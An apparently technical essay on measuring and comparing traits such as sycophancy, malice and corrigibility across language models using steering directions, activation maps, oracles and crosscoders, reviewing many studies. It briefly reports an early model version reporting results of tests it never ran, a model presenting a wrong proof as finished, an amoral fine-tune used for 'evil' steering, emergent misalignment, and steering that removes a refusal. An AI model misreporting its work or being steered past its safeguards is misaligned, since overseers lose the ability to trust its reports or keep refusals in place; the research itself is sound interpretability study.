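Gpt-oss refused to write malicious examples when the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, so there were no malicious responses to contrast with the opposite ones. Zeng and colleagues instead used AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a public version of the same model fine-tuned to comply with requests regardless of ethics. Its responses averaged 56 for evil under the malicious prompts and 4 under the opposite ones, a large enough difference to extract a direction.

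They then added this direction to the original gpt-oss. The average evil score rose to 62 at the most effective layer and strength. The standard deviation was 44, close to the maximum of about 49 for that average on a 100-point scale. Most responses must therefore have scored near 0 or near 100, so adding the direction seems to have worked fully on some and failed on others. Many of the failures began in the model's written reasoning, where it described its output as heading toward harmful content and then changed course.

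This result shows that a direction extracted from a fine-tuned model can steer its parent, so a failed extraction doesn't prove that a direction is missing. It is weaker evidence that the direction measures malice in gpt-oss. Zeng and colleagues did not test random or label-shuffled directions, and they don't claim to have found a unique direction for harmfulness. The judge was again gpt-oss itself. Fine-tuning a model to comply with any request may also have changed how it represents "evil", in which case the transferred direction could partly represent compliance.

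The audit also illustrates why steering effects are a poor measure of how much of a trait each checkpoint has. A model that scores 95 on helpfulness can gain at most 5 points, however good the direction is. The unsteered score alone was enough to predict the final category for 92.5% of Qwen's traits and 88.5% of gpt-oss's. If A scores 20 for sycophancy in January and 75 in March, steering can add up to 80 points in January but only 25 in March.

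Changing one trait may also affect how another responds to steering. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen along two trait directions at once for 171 pairs of traits. In 40 pairs, both traits came out more than 20 points weaker than when each was steered separately. Both traits in each of these pairs were steerable and not strongly expressed by Qwen by default. If training works somewhat like steering along an additional direction, it could weaken the effect of January's sycophancy direction even if that direction still represents sycophancy.

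### Internal readouts in system cards

Some system cards, the reports developers publish on how they tested a new model, now include internal readouts. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares such readouts between successive Claude models. The readouts concern emotions instead of character traits, but the method is similar. Researchers derive a direction for each emotion from stories in which characters experience it.

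Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending, and took readings at the last token before each response. It then subtracted the readings for simple factual questions and averaged related emotions into six groups. For comparison, it used prompts in which a user expresses mild distress. For Mythos Preview, the card gives these figures:

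| Prompt | Sadness | Joy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | 0 (by definition) | 0 (by definition) |
| Questions about the model's circumstances | 0.014 | −0.004 |
| The same questions in positive wording | 0.007 | 0 |
| Mild user distress | 0.043 | −0.028 |

The card gives no unit for these figures, so an auditor could not compare the 0.014 with a raw figure from another model. Anthropic mainly compares readings within each model. In most earlier models, questions about their circumstances produced readings similar to those for user distress. In Mythos Preview, the sadness reading for these questions was only about a third of the reading for user distress. A ratio like this is safer than a raw reading, because the subtraction removes any constant offset and the division removes the unit.

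The comparison still depends on user distress being equally sad to every model. Anthropic points out that the same pattern would appear if Mythos Preview represented users' distress more negatively than earlier models did, but represented its own circumstances no differently. The researchers therefore added a set of demanding tasks for comparison. In Mythos Preview, joy was about as high for questions about its circumstances as for these tasks, while in other models it was notably higher for the tasks. This supports the interpretation that Mythos Preview represents its own circumstances differently, provided that the tasks are a stable reference point across models.

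The readings also correlated only moderately with a judge's scores for Mythos Preview's responses. Across several emotional dimensions, the correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for how positive or negative the emotion was.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the directions may track situations people usually describe in emotional terms, such as running out of options, rather than emotions themselves. In one episode, the reading for desperation rose while Mythos Preview struggled with an impossible proof and fell once it settled on a trivial approach. Readings for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. Peiris considers this easier to explain if the directions track the situation, since the model had achieved nothing to be satisfied about. That argument seems hasty, because a person who wrongly believes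 a proof is finished would be satisfied too. But the broader concern is reasonable. If the sadness direction partly tracks the kind of conversation, a lower reading in a newer model could mean that that model treats the questions as a different kind of conversation.

In June, Anthropic also reported emotion readings for Claude Mythos 5. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos*, readings for joy and tranquility were higher, and those for sadness and fear lower, when the question began with a greeting from Anthropic's model welfare team. Using the same greeting for every model would not fully remove this effect from comparisons between them, because an older model might react to it less.

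Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 measures character traits with judge-rated scores out of 10, averaged over about 4,100 investigations per model. On these scores, Mythos 5.1 is less warm and less fun than Mythos 5, and more discouraging or moralizing. The card also examines the model's activations, using a tool that turns each one into a written explanation. In one case, the explanations indicated that an early version of the model knew it had never run the tests whose results it was reporting. Such explanations are useful for investigating a single response, but they don't give an auditor a trait score to compare between models.

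## Mapping a trait direction from one model family to another

If model A is a Qwen and model B is a Llama, they don't share coordinates, unlike two checkpoints of A. The auditor can extract a sycophancy direction in A and translate it into B's space, instead of extracting another one in B. The translation uses an activation map, a fitted function that converts activations or directions from one model's space to another's.

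To map a trait direction from model A to model B, a researcher runs the same texts through both models and records one activation per text from each. The researcher then fits a function that turns A's activations into B's as closely as possible and applies it to A's trait direction. The texts need no labels and may have nothing to do with the trait.

### Three ways to fit the map

Let X be a table of A's activations with one row per text, and Y the same for B, after subtracting each model's average over the texts. Least squares chooses the matrix W that makes the mapped activations as close as possible to B's real ones:

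minimize ‖XW − Y‖², which gives W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large entries in W. The researcher chooses its strength, α:

minimize ‖XW − Y‖² + α‖W‖², which gives W = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹XᵀY

The penalty makes the map less sensitive to noise, and it gives a unique answer even when there are fewer texts than entries in an activation. Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections:

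minimize ‖XR − Y‖² subject to RᵀR = I, which gives R = UVᵀ

Here U and V come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which splits XᵀY into a rotation (U), a stretch along separate axes (Σ) and another rotation (Vᵀ). Procrustes leaves out the stretch.

All three maps preserve sums and proportions, so doubling a direction in A doubles its image in B. Only Procrustes also preserves lengths and angles.

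For example, suppose four texts have activations of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in A, and (0, 4), (0, −4), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in B. B's space is A's space rotated 90 degrees, with one axis doubled. In A, the sycophancy direction is (3, 4) and the warmth direction is (4, −3), so these directions are perpendicular.

| Map | Where (x, y) goes | Sycophancy direction | Its length | Warmth direction | Cosine between the two |
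|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model A) | (x, y) | (3, 4) | 5 | (4, −3) | 0 |
| Least squares | (−y, 2x) | (−4, 6) | 7.2 | (3, 8) | 0.58 |
| Ridge, α = 2 | (−0.5y, 1.6x) | (−2, 4.8) | 5.2 | (1.5, 6.4) | 0.81 |
| Procrustes | (−y, x) | (−4, 3) | 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |

Least squares is exactly right here because B stretches the space and the data contain no noise. Procrustes misses the stretch. Ridge exaggerates it, because A's activations vary little along y, so the penalty shrinks y more than x. With real activations, a stretch is much harder to distinguish from noise.

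If the models differ in width, Procrustes can't be a full rotation, and mapping into the narrower model loses some dimensions, which shrinks distances. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) used a Procrustes map and a single scale factor to carry 171 emotion directions between Gemma models whose activations have 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 entries. The median cosine similarity between a mapped direction and the target model's own was 0.972. That is very high, but the models belong to one family, and the comparison included emotions used to fit the map.

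The number of texts also limits the map. After centering, 600 texts span at most 599 dimensions, so a map fitted on them loses any part of the trait direction outside those dimensions.

### Matching tokens and layers

Models from different families often split the same text into different tokens, so the seventeenth token in A may have no counterpart in B. Researchers therefore reduce each text to one activation per model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) used the activation at the last token of the prompt, which can draw on everything before it. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) took the highest value that each entry of the activation reached anywhere in the text. When the average was used instead, a measure of how well Procrustes carried features into Llama fell from 0.49 to 0.44. Trait directions usually come from averages over a whole response,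 so a map fitted on last tokens may not suit them perfectly.

Models also differ in their number of layers, so researchers usually pair layers at the same relative depth. Alpman and Altun chose the layer 60% of the way through, which is the 22nd of 36 in Qwen3-4B and the 29th of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. Another option is to count back from the last layer. Both methods assume that each layer in one model has exactly one counterpart in the other.

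*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* drops that assumption. For each layer of the target model, its method learns a set of weights over all the source model's layers, combines their activations with those weights, and applies a map shared by all layers to the result. The paper fitted these maps for 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using about 1,000 training conversations. The weights roughly followed relative depth, but each target layer's weights were spread over several neighboring source layers. Keeping only the most heavily weighted source layer made the results substantially worse.

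The paper tested the maps by checking whether the real target activation closest to each mapped activation came from the same prompt. From smaller to larger models, this was true for 81% of prompts, compared with 69% when the method used relative depth. The gain was smaller when the paper used the maps to transfer a classifier for hallucinated answers between models. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. From smaller to larger models, the AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.664 with relative depth. From larger to smaller models, it was 0.658, compared with 0.654.

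The layer weights in these maps change with the prompt. This is a drawback for trait readings, because a step of 1 along A's sycophancy direction may correspond to steps of different sizes in B depending on the prompt.

### Steering with a mapped direction

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of mapped directions, in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They fitted least-squares maps between Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B and tried them on eleven concepts, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from humans), sycophancy and happiness. For corrigibility and sycophancy, they measured the probability that the model gave to the corrigible or sycophantic answer on 50 two-choice questions. For happiness, GPT-4o mini graded free responses from 0 to 10. The table shows the results for Llama2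 with directions mapped from Qwen2.

| Concept | No steering | Llama2's own direction | Qwen2's direction, map fitted on the same concept | Qwen2's direction, map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 73.6% |
| Sycophancy | 69.2% | 70.1% | 70.0% | 73.4% |
| Happiness | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.16 | 6.34 |

Qwen2's corrigibility direction seems to work as well in Llama2 as Llama2's own. But this result is nearly guaranteed by the way the map was fitted. The corrigibility data contain only 290 items, while an activation in these models has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. With so few texts, least squares can usually match every one of B's activations exactly, so that XW = Y. The corrigibility direction is an average of differences between activations from those same texts, which makes it a weighted sum of the rows of X. Writing the weights as c, so that v_A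 = cX, the mapped direction is

v_A W = cXW = cY = v_B

The map returns B's own direction whatever the relationship between the two models, and would do so even if A's activations were random numbers. Happiness, with 204 items, has much the same problem, although its direction is calculated slightly differently.

Fitting the map on another concept's texts is a real test of transfer. With such a map, Qwen2's corrigibility direction still raised Llama2's score by about 10 points, and Llama3.1's raised it by 20, so some of the effect does transfer. Llama3.1 and Llama2 have the same width, so Llama3.1's direction can also be added to Llama2 without a map, but this lowered the score to 56.0%.

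Huang and colleagues conclude that different concepts share the same linear map between two models. The happiness result qualifies this, since a map fitted on another concept gave less than a quarter of the improvement that the happiness map gave. Weaker steering may explain part of the difference, because they chose the steering strength by hand and used 1.5 with the happiness map but 1.0 with the other one. From Qwen2 to Llama3.1, happiness reached 7.72 with either map, although the map from the other concept needed a strength of 4 instead of 2.5.

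We can learn little about maps from the sycophancy experiment because even a model's own direction barely works. Llama2's own direction raised the probability of sycophantic answers by less than one point. Steering Qwen2 and Llama3.1 with their own directions slightly lowered the sycophancy grades that GPT-4o mini gave their free responses. The largest increase in the sycophancy row of the table came from the map fitted on another concept, which is hard to explain if the direction represents sycophancy.

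Puri and colleagues fitted their maps on far more data, 500,000 short texts. They worked from a labeled set of features in Gemma 2 2B, such as one for chess terminology. They used examples of ten concepts to build directions in Gemma, mapped these to Llama 3.1 8B, and compared them with directions built in Llama from the same examples. A score of 0 meant steering added no texts about the concept, and 100 meant every text was about it. Averaged over five layers, Llama's own directions scored 37.8 and those mapped with Procrustes scored 32.2, a gap of 5.6 points. At layer 19 the gap was 14 points. Directions mapped with linear regression averaged 4.6, not much better than random directions at 2.5.

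This is better evidence than the same-concept results of Huang and colleagues, because the map was fitted on different texts from those that defined the directions. But the concepts were topics such as gardening and video games. It is easier to make a model mention gardening than to make it flatter someone, and a judge can notice a mention of gardening more easily than flattery.

### Reading along a mapped direction

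A direction that works for steering may still give incorrect readings. In the two-dimensional example, the first text has an activation of (2, 0) in A, and its projection onto (3, 4) is 1.2. In B, its activation is (0, 4), and its projection onto the least-squares direction (−4, 6) is 3.3. To reproduce A's readings for all four texts, the auditor would have to take the dot product of B's activations with (−4, 1.5) and divide by 5. The cosine similarity between (−4, 1.5) and the least-squares direction is only 0.81.

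Stretching an axis has opposite effects on steering and reading. If an axis is twice as long in B as in A, steering B along it takes a push twice as large, but reading B's activations requires giving each unit half the weight. A rotation doesn't stretch any axis, so the same mapped direction works for both. With other maps, a researcher can avoid the problem by fitting the map from B to A, using it to move B's activations into A's space, and reading them along A's original direction.

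Alpman and Altun mapped directions between 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo). They fitted each map on 600 neutral sentences and tested whether a direction from one model could classify texts in another. Mapped directions mostly worked well when the label depended only on the text, such as whether a request was unsafe. On what Alpman and Altun call input-property tasks, mapped directions kept 94% to 99.5% of the native directions' advantage over guessing.

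Sycophancy transferred less well. Here the label depended on whether the target model switched its answer to agree with the user. A direction calculated as a difference of averages, like the trait directions in earlier sections, had an AUROC of 0.78 in its own model and 0.71 after mapping. The AUROC of a logistic classifier, which also accounts for how activations vary within each class, fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

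Part of the explanation is that different models give in on different prompts. Agreement between models was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On shared prompts where the user's view went against the model's answer, this disagreement accounted for nearly all of the drop for the difference of averages. Across all 300 prompts it accounted for only 31%, and the rest came from the direction itself. These percentages are rough because the test covered 32 claims and four models. Still, they show that a mapped direction can accurately carry over what predicts sycophancy in A, yet predict poorly when B will be sycophantic.

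Procrustes transferred directions better than ridge and several more flexible maps, although those maps reproduced the neutral sentences' activations better. Their cosine similarities were 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 for Procrustes. Their typical AUROC over four main tasks, which did not include sycophancy, was 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for Procrustes. Using 20,000 sentences did not change the order.

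Alpman and Altun attribute this to the shrinking in the ridge example. About 97% of the variation among the neutral sentences lay in a quarter of the dimensions, so a regression could fit them well while making little use of the rest. But for one task, separating mathematics problems, almost 40% of the native direction lay in the other three quarters. Ridge shrank the least variable quarter about seven times as much as the most variable one. A trait direction may well have the same problem, since neutral sentences from an encyclopedia vary little in sycophancy.

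Regression can also work better than Procrustes. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) mapped directions for single words between language models. Each direction was the one that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted the maps on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. For each test word, they steered the receiving model with the mapped direction and with its own direction, and compared how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. In the middle layers, the correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.85 with ridge regression and 0.78 with Procrustes. Ridge may have done better here because the maps were fitted on the same kind of direction they were tested on.

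None of these tests shows that a mapped reading has the same zero point in both models. AUROC depends only on the order of readings within one model. Centering removes any difference between the models' averages, as does standardizing each model on its own responses. A map fitted with centering therefore assumes that the two models are, on average, equally sycophantic on the texts used to fit it.

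### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the usual explanation for why a simple map might work between models that different companies trained on different data. According to the hypothesis, as models grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. If A and B have both learned the same relations among concepts, a rotation might be enough to align them.

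Murphy and Brostow also point out that the angles between directions are a real property of each model because, with normalization, stretching the activation space along one axis would change the model's output. This doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles, and they offer the Platonic hypothesis as a conjectured explanation.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) is the main challenge to the hypothesis. It argues that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models' representations have no real similarity. Wider activations produce more chance similarity for a given number of texts. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the most similar pair. The number of pairs grows from 144 for two 12-layer models to 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

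To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which text went with which activation and recalculated the score, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items were nearest neighbors, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this more limited convergence "Aristotelian".

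Other papers have since disputed how to read this result:

- *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting for the best pair of layers can itself remove the trend, so overall convergence remains an open question.
- *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and overall measures also differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.
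- *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to others appears only when researchers measure the overlap between nearest neighbors.
- *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that models trained on large datasets may simply develop similar useful structures, without converging on reality itself.

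An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it is mostly about whether similarity grows as models improve. A map between A and B only requires that those two models are similar enough now. The evidence for such similarity among language models is fairly strong. Murphy and Brostow compared how 23 language models arrange word directions at a fixed relative depth, using a measure corrected for chance similarity. Models from different families scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The similarity stopped rising above about a billion parameters.

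The finding about distances matters more for trait scores, because a projection is a distance along a line. If the same responses are near each other in both models but the distances between them differ, a map between the models may preserve the order of the scores reasonably well and still get their scale wrong.

### Translating activations into words

An auditor could also compare A and B without a map between them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. The auditor could ask the same question about A and B, such as whether the speaker is trying to please the user, and compare the answers.

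The wording would be the same for both models, but A and B would each have their own oracle, because an oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it interprets (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026). The paper also describes blind spots, where an oracle fails to report a particular concept. If A's oracle had a blind spot for flattery and B's did not, B would look more sycophantic even if the two models were equally sycophantic.

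*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. The auditor would then get the equivalent of a judge-rated score, but with more work.

Using a single oracle for both models would remove one source of difference. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a shared decoder, based on Qwen3-4B, to describe activations from several model families. It still needs a kind of fitted map, because an adapter has to bring those activations into the decoder. The paper compares models by how closely the descriptions match reference texts. Models generally scored higher when they decoded their own activations, although the shared decoder remained competitive for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. There appears to be no published test of whether a shared decoder describes equally sycophantic activations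 from two families as equally sycophantic.

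## Testing whether a mapped direction still measures the same trait

Suppose the auditor maps model A's sycophancy direction into model B and subtracts it from B's activations, and flattering responses fall from 60 in 100 to 30. The mapped direction may represent sycophancy in B, but an arbitrary change of the same size to B's activations might have had the same effect. Flattery requires B to identify what the user has done and praise it fluently, so a change that makes B's responses vaguer, terser or slightly incoherent will reduce flattery along with many other behaviors.

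Specificity controls test this by repeating the experiment with other directions of equal length:

- A random direction shows what the size of the push does by itself.
- An orthogonal direction is a random one with any component along the tested direction removed. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the tested one anyway, so these two controls should usually agree.
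- A wrong-layer direction comes from a different layer of the model, so it has real structure but in the wrong place.
- A wrong-source direction comes from a different model than the intended one.
- A mapped random direction starts as a random direction in A and goes through the same activation map, which shows whether the map turns any input into an effective push.

The wrong-source control is hard to interpret because, if A, B and a third model all represent sycophancy and the maps work, the third model's direction should work in B too.

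### Four models trained on insecure code

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, applied such controls to directions mapped between model families. The experiment used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on code with security holes makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Syed fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on the same set of about 6,000 examples and gave each model 115 prompts, most of them unrelated to programming. Syed then measured code spillover, the number of responses that contained code or described insecure programming. Each original model gave 4 such responses, and the fine-tuned models gave 43 to 76.

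For each model, Syed averaged the activations at the final layer and the last token of the prompt, then subtracted the original version's average from the fine-tuned version's average. The resulting direction includes everything that fine-tuning changed on those prompts, and misalignment may be only part of that.

Subtracting a model's own direction cut spillover by 21 to 51 responses. A control counted as matching the real direction if it achieved at least half that reduction. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, no control matched it, and the random and orthogonal directions changed the total by at most 2 responses. In Gemma, one of four random directions matched the real one.

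Syed then mapped each direction into the other three models with ridge regression. The table shows how many fewer of the 115 responses had code spillover after subtracting each direction. The diagonal shows the results for each model's own direction.

| Source of the direction | Into Gemma | Into Qwen | Into Ministral | Into Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 | 43 | 20 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 38 | 25 | 46 |
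| Ministral-3-3B | 0 | 1 | 38 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 |

Six of the twelve mapped directions had a substantial effect, and Gemma's direction worked better in Qwen than Qwen's own. But in all six cases a random direction produced at least half of the reduction, and in five an orthogonal direction did too. Syed concludes that mapped directions change behavior, but that where they point is not the reason.

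The smallest of the six effects, a reduction of 13, may only reflect variation between runs. When Syed generated the responses a second time without steering, Llama's total rose by 11, from 72 to 83. A single random direction is also an unreliable control. For Gemma's direction in Qwen, the random control matched the real direction's effect and the orthogonal control did not, although the two controls are nearly the same kind of push. Testing dozens of random directions would give a range of effects to compare with the real direction's.

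### Why the effects run one way

Syed describes Gemma and Qwen as "donors" and Llama as a "receiver", but the table suggests a simpler pattern. It lists the models by how far fine-tuning moved their activations, from an effect size of 614 in Gemma to 19 in Llama. (Their behavior doesn't follow this order, since Gemma had the least spillover.) Every mapped direction worked if it came from a model with a larger shift than the target's and failed if it came from one with a smaller shift.

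The likely reason is the length of the mapped directions. Random directions as long as Llama's own direction changed at most 2 responses, while random directions as long as the one mapped from Qwen cut spillover by at least 23. Both kinds were tested in the same fine-tuned model, so the second kind was probably much longer. If so, directions from Gemma and Qwen disrupted the other models because they were too long, and directions from Llama did nothing because they were too short. Neither result would show whether the models represent misalignment in the same way. A fairer test would rescale each mapped direction to the length of the target model's own direction before running the controls.

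### A poor map or no shared trait

The map may also have been poor. Syed seems to have fitted it on the same 115 prompts, while an activation in these models has well over a thousand entries, so the map may have lost much of each direction.

The fit probably also left out the activations of either the original models or the fine-tuned ones, because Llama's mapped direction had no effect in Qwen. If the fit had included both sets, ridge regression with a small penalty would have nearly reproduced Qwen's own direction, for the same algebraic reason as in the same-concept tests by Huang and colleagues, and the mapped direction would have worked about as well as Qwen's own.

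Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested how much the map matters. They used a refusal direction, the average activation for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. They mapped this direction between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and scaled the mapped direction, the target model's own direction and the controls to the same length. The table shows the effect of each mapped direction and control as a share of the effect of the target's own direction, averaged over 100 pairs of models.

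| Direction added to the target | Texts used to fit the map | Share of the target's own effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped refusal direction | Grade-school math problems only | 2% |
| Mapped refusal direction | 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Mapped refusal direction | The same questions, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions | 102% |
| Mapped random direction | 5,400 ordinary questions | 0% |
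| Random direction | None | 1% |

Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences by coverage, meaning how much of the source direction survives the fit. For a ridge map with penalty α and source activations X, they calculate

c = ‖vS‖ / ‖v‖, where S = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹XᵀX

In the earlier example with four texts and α = 2, S keeps 80% of the first coordinate and 50% of the second. The sycophancy direction (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 2), and its length falls from 5 to about 3.1, so c is 0.62. If the texts had not varied along the second coordinate, the result would have been (2.4, 0), which points in a different direction. Refusal directions with a coverage of at least 0.95 averaged 99% of the target's own effect, while those below 0.8 averaged 4%. Auditors can calculate c without any labels from the target model, so they should almost always report it.

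A poor map could therefore plausibly explain Syed's result, but a better map might still have failed. The 102% is weaker evidence of shared structure than the 54%, because once the fit includes harmful and harmless instructions, the map can learn how the target separates them, and any source model that also separates them can supply a working direction. Harmfulness is also a property of the request, a kind of property that Alpman and Altun found much easier to transfer than sycophancy.

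### Outcomes that a disturbance can imitate

Huang and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the fitted map with a matrix of random numbers. Unlike Syed's controls, theirs did not reproduce the intended effect, and they concluded that the fitted map was indispensable. But their score was the probability that a model assigns to one of two answers, which they usually tried to raise. A badly disturbed model chooses more or less at random, so its score moves toward 50% wherever it started. These are some of the results for Qwen2 with directions from Llama2.

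| Concept | No steering | Fitted map | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 92.2% | 94.6% | 46.4% |
| Corrigibility | 54.3% | 75.1% | 48.9% |
| Coordination with other AIs | 9.4% | 11.3% | 48.8% |

The random map sharply lowered the refusal score, which counts as a failure only because the aim was to raise it. For coordination with other AIs, it raised the score far more than the fitted map did. Huang and colleagues recognize this problem and attribute such gains to chance. Their control is therefore most informative for concepts like corrigibility, where the fitted map moves the score well away from 50%. A random matrix also doesn't preserve the length of the steering vector, so it may have disturbed the model much more than the fitted map did.

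A drop in code spillover is easy to imitate because spillover starts high and Syed aimed to lower it. Raising spillover is a harder test, and even the models' own directions mostly failed it. Adding them to the original models raised spillover from 4 to 14 in Qwen and not at all in the other three models.

A good outcome measure doesn't move in the predicted direction because of noise. Refusal of harmless requests is a good measure because random pushes in the refusal experiment almost never caused it. Another option is to predict a whole pattern of changes, as Murphy and Brostow did when they steered toward single words. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched word pairs, the resulting pattern did not correlate positively with the pattern produced by the receiving model's own direction.

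Two steering vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because the model may be more sensitive to some directions than to others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore matched real and random vectors by side effect, measured as the change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences. They steered three models toward saying "I don't know". Among wrong answers that a model seldom repeated when asked again, the real direction raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

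The same pushes also corrected some wrong answers, but pushes in a random direction did too, so the corrections don't show that steering helped the models recall the facts. Among errors for which the model had given the right answer in another attempt, the real direction corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, and the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The real direction's effect was therefore specific for one outcome but not for another, which means a control applies only to the outcome it was run on.

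### Controls for readings

An auditor who wants to read a trait in B rather than steer it should check that the mapped direction separates sycophantic from candid responses better than a mapped random direction does. Armstrong and colleagues ran this kind of test on positive and negative film reviews. The direction mapped with ordinary questions classified 81.7% of reviews correctly, compared with 89.5% for the target model's own direction and 47.5% for a mapped random one.

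A direction that fails a steering control may still be useful for reading. Sadeghi and Becker mapped directions for truthfulness and sentiment between their three models. For reading, the mapped directions kept 81% to 91% of the performance above chance. For steering, they kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and in 11 of 12 cases the share was lower than for reading. Part of this difference may come from the maps.

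When used to read a trait within each model, the usual direction, a difference of averages, had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. A version that gave less weight to directions in which responses of the same kind vary widely reached 0.96 to 0.98. Both versions use the same examples, so an auditor could improve the readings without collecting new data.

Comparing a mapped direction with random directions can't rule out that it measures a related trait. A mapped sycophancy direction could pass every control described so far and still track warmth instead, since the two traits often occur in the same responses. To check for this, the auditor could also map A's warmth direction and measure both directions in B on two groups of responses, one warm but candid and the other cold but flattering. The sycophancy reading should be higher for the second group.

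### A shared dictionary instead of a map

A crosscoder describes the activations of two models with a single dictionary of features instead of mapping one model's activation space onto the other's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to apply one to models with different architectures. Its dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B has 131,072 features, and each shared feature has one direction in Llama and another in Qwen.

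For each token, the crosscoder calculates a score for every feature from each model's activation, averages the two models' scores, and keeps only the highest 200 or so. It then rebuilds each model's activation by multiplying that model's feature directions by the remaining scores and adding the results. If a praise feature scores 2 and its direction is (1, 0) in one model and (0, 3) in the other, it contributes (2, 0) to the first rebuilt activation and (0, 6) to the second. Training adjusts the directions and the scoring until both rebuilt activations are close to the real ones.

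Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs of activations, far more than were available for any of the linear maps above except Puri and colleagues'. To pair tokens, they extended the shorter piece of text until the two pieces matched. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", they pair the activation at "1989" with the one at "9".

To test the dictionary, they extracted a sycophancy direction in Llama by the usual method. They found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Adding this averaged direction to Qwen produced sycophantic responses that they describe as "strikingly similar" to those of the steered Llama.

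They did not report a random control of equal size, as Syed points out. This omission matters less here than in Syed's experiment, because a random push is unlikely to make a model flatter people. A random blend of shared features would be a more demanding control, since features from a trained dictionary affect text more coherently than noise does. It is also unclear how much of the sycophancy direction was translated. The most similar single feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with that direction, so it accounts for about 14% of the direction's squared length. The blend could have included praise but left out the tendency to give in to disagreement, and the responses might still have looked similar.

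A shared dictionary doesn't put two models' scores on the same scale. The crosscoder averages the scores from Llama and Qwen, so each text gets one praise score instead of one for each model. An auditor could score each model's activations separately, but would again have to show that a 2 from Llama and a 2 from Qwen mean the same amount of praise.

### Features found in only one model

Ordinary crosscoders tend to find shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the total error more than a feature that helps rebuild only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model, and these features can't help rebuild the other model's activations.

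One of Qwen's reserved features was for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. Adding it produced propaganda-like text, and subtracting it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second pair of models, gpt-oss-20b had a feature that controlled copyright refusals. Adding it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

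To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, they fitted a separate linear map, used it to carry the feature's direction to the other model, and steered both models. A judge model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. The features above all scored 5, the maximum. But a shared feature could also score 5 if the map covered it poorly, as happened with the math-only map in the refusal experiment. A coverage score for each feature would help to show whether a high exclusivity score came from an exclusive feature or a poor map.

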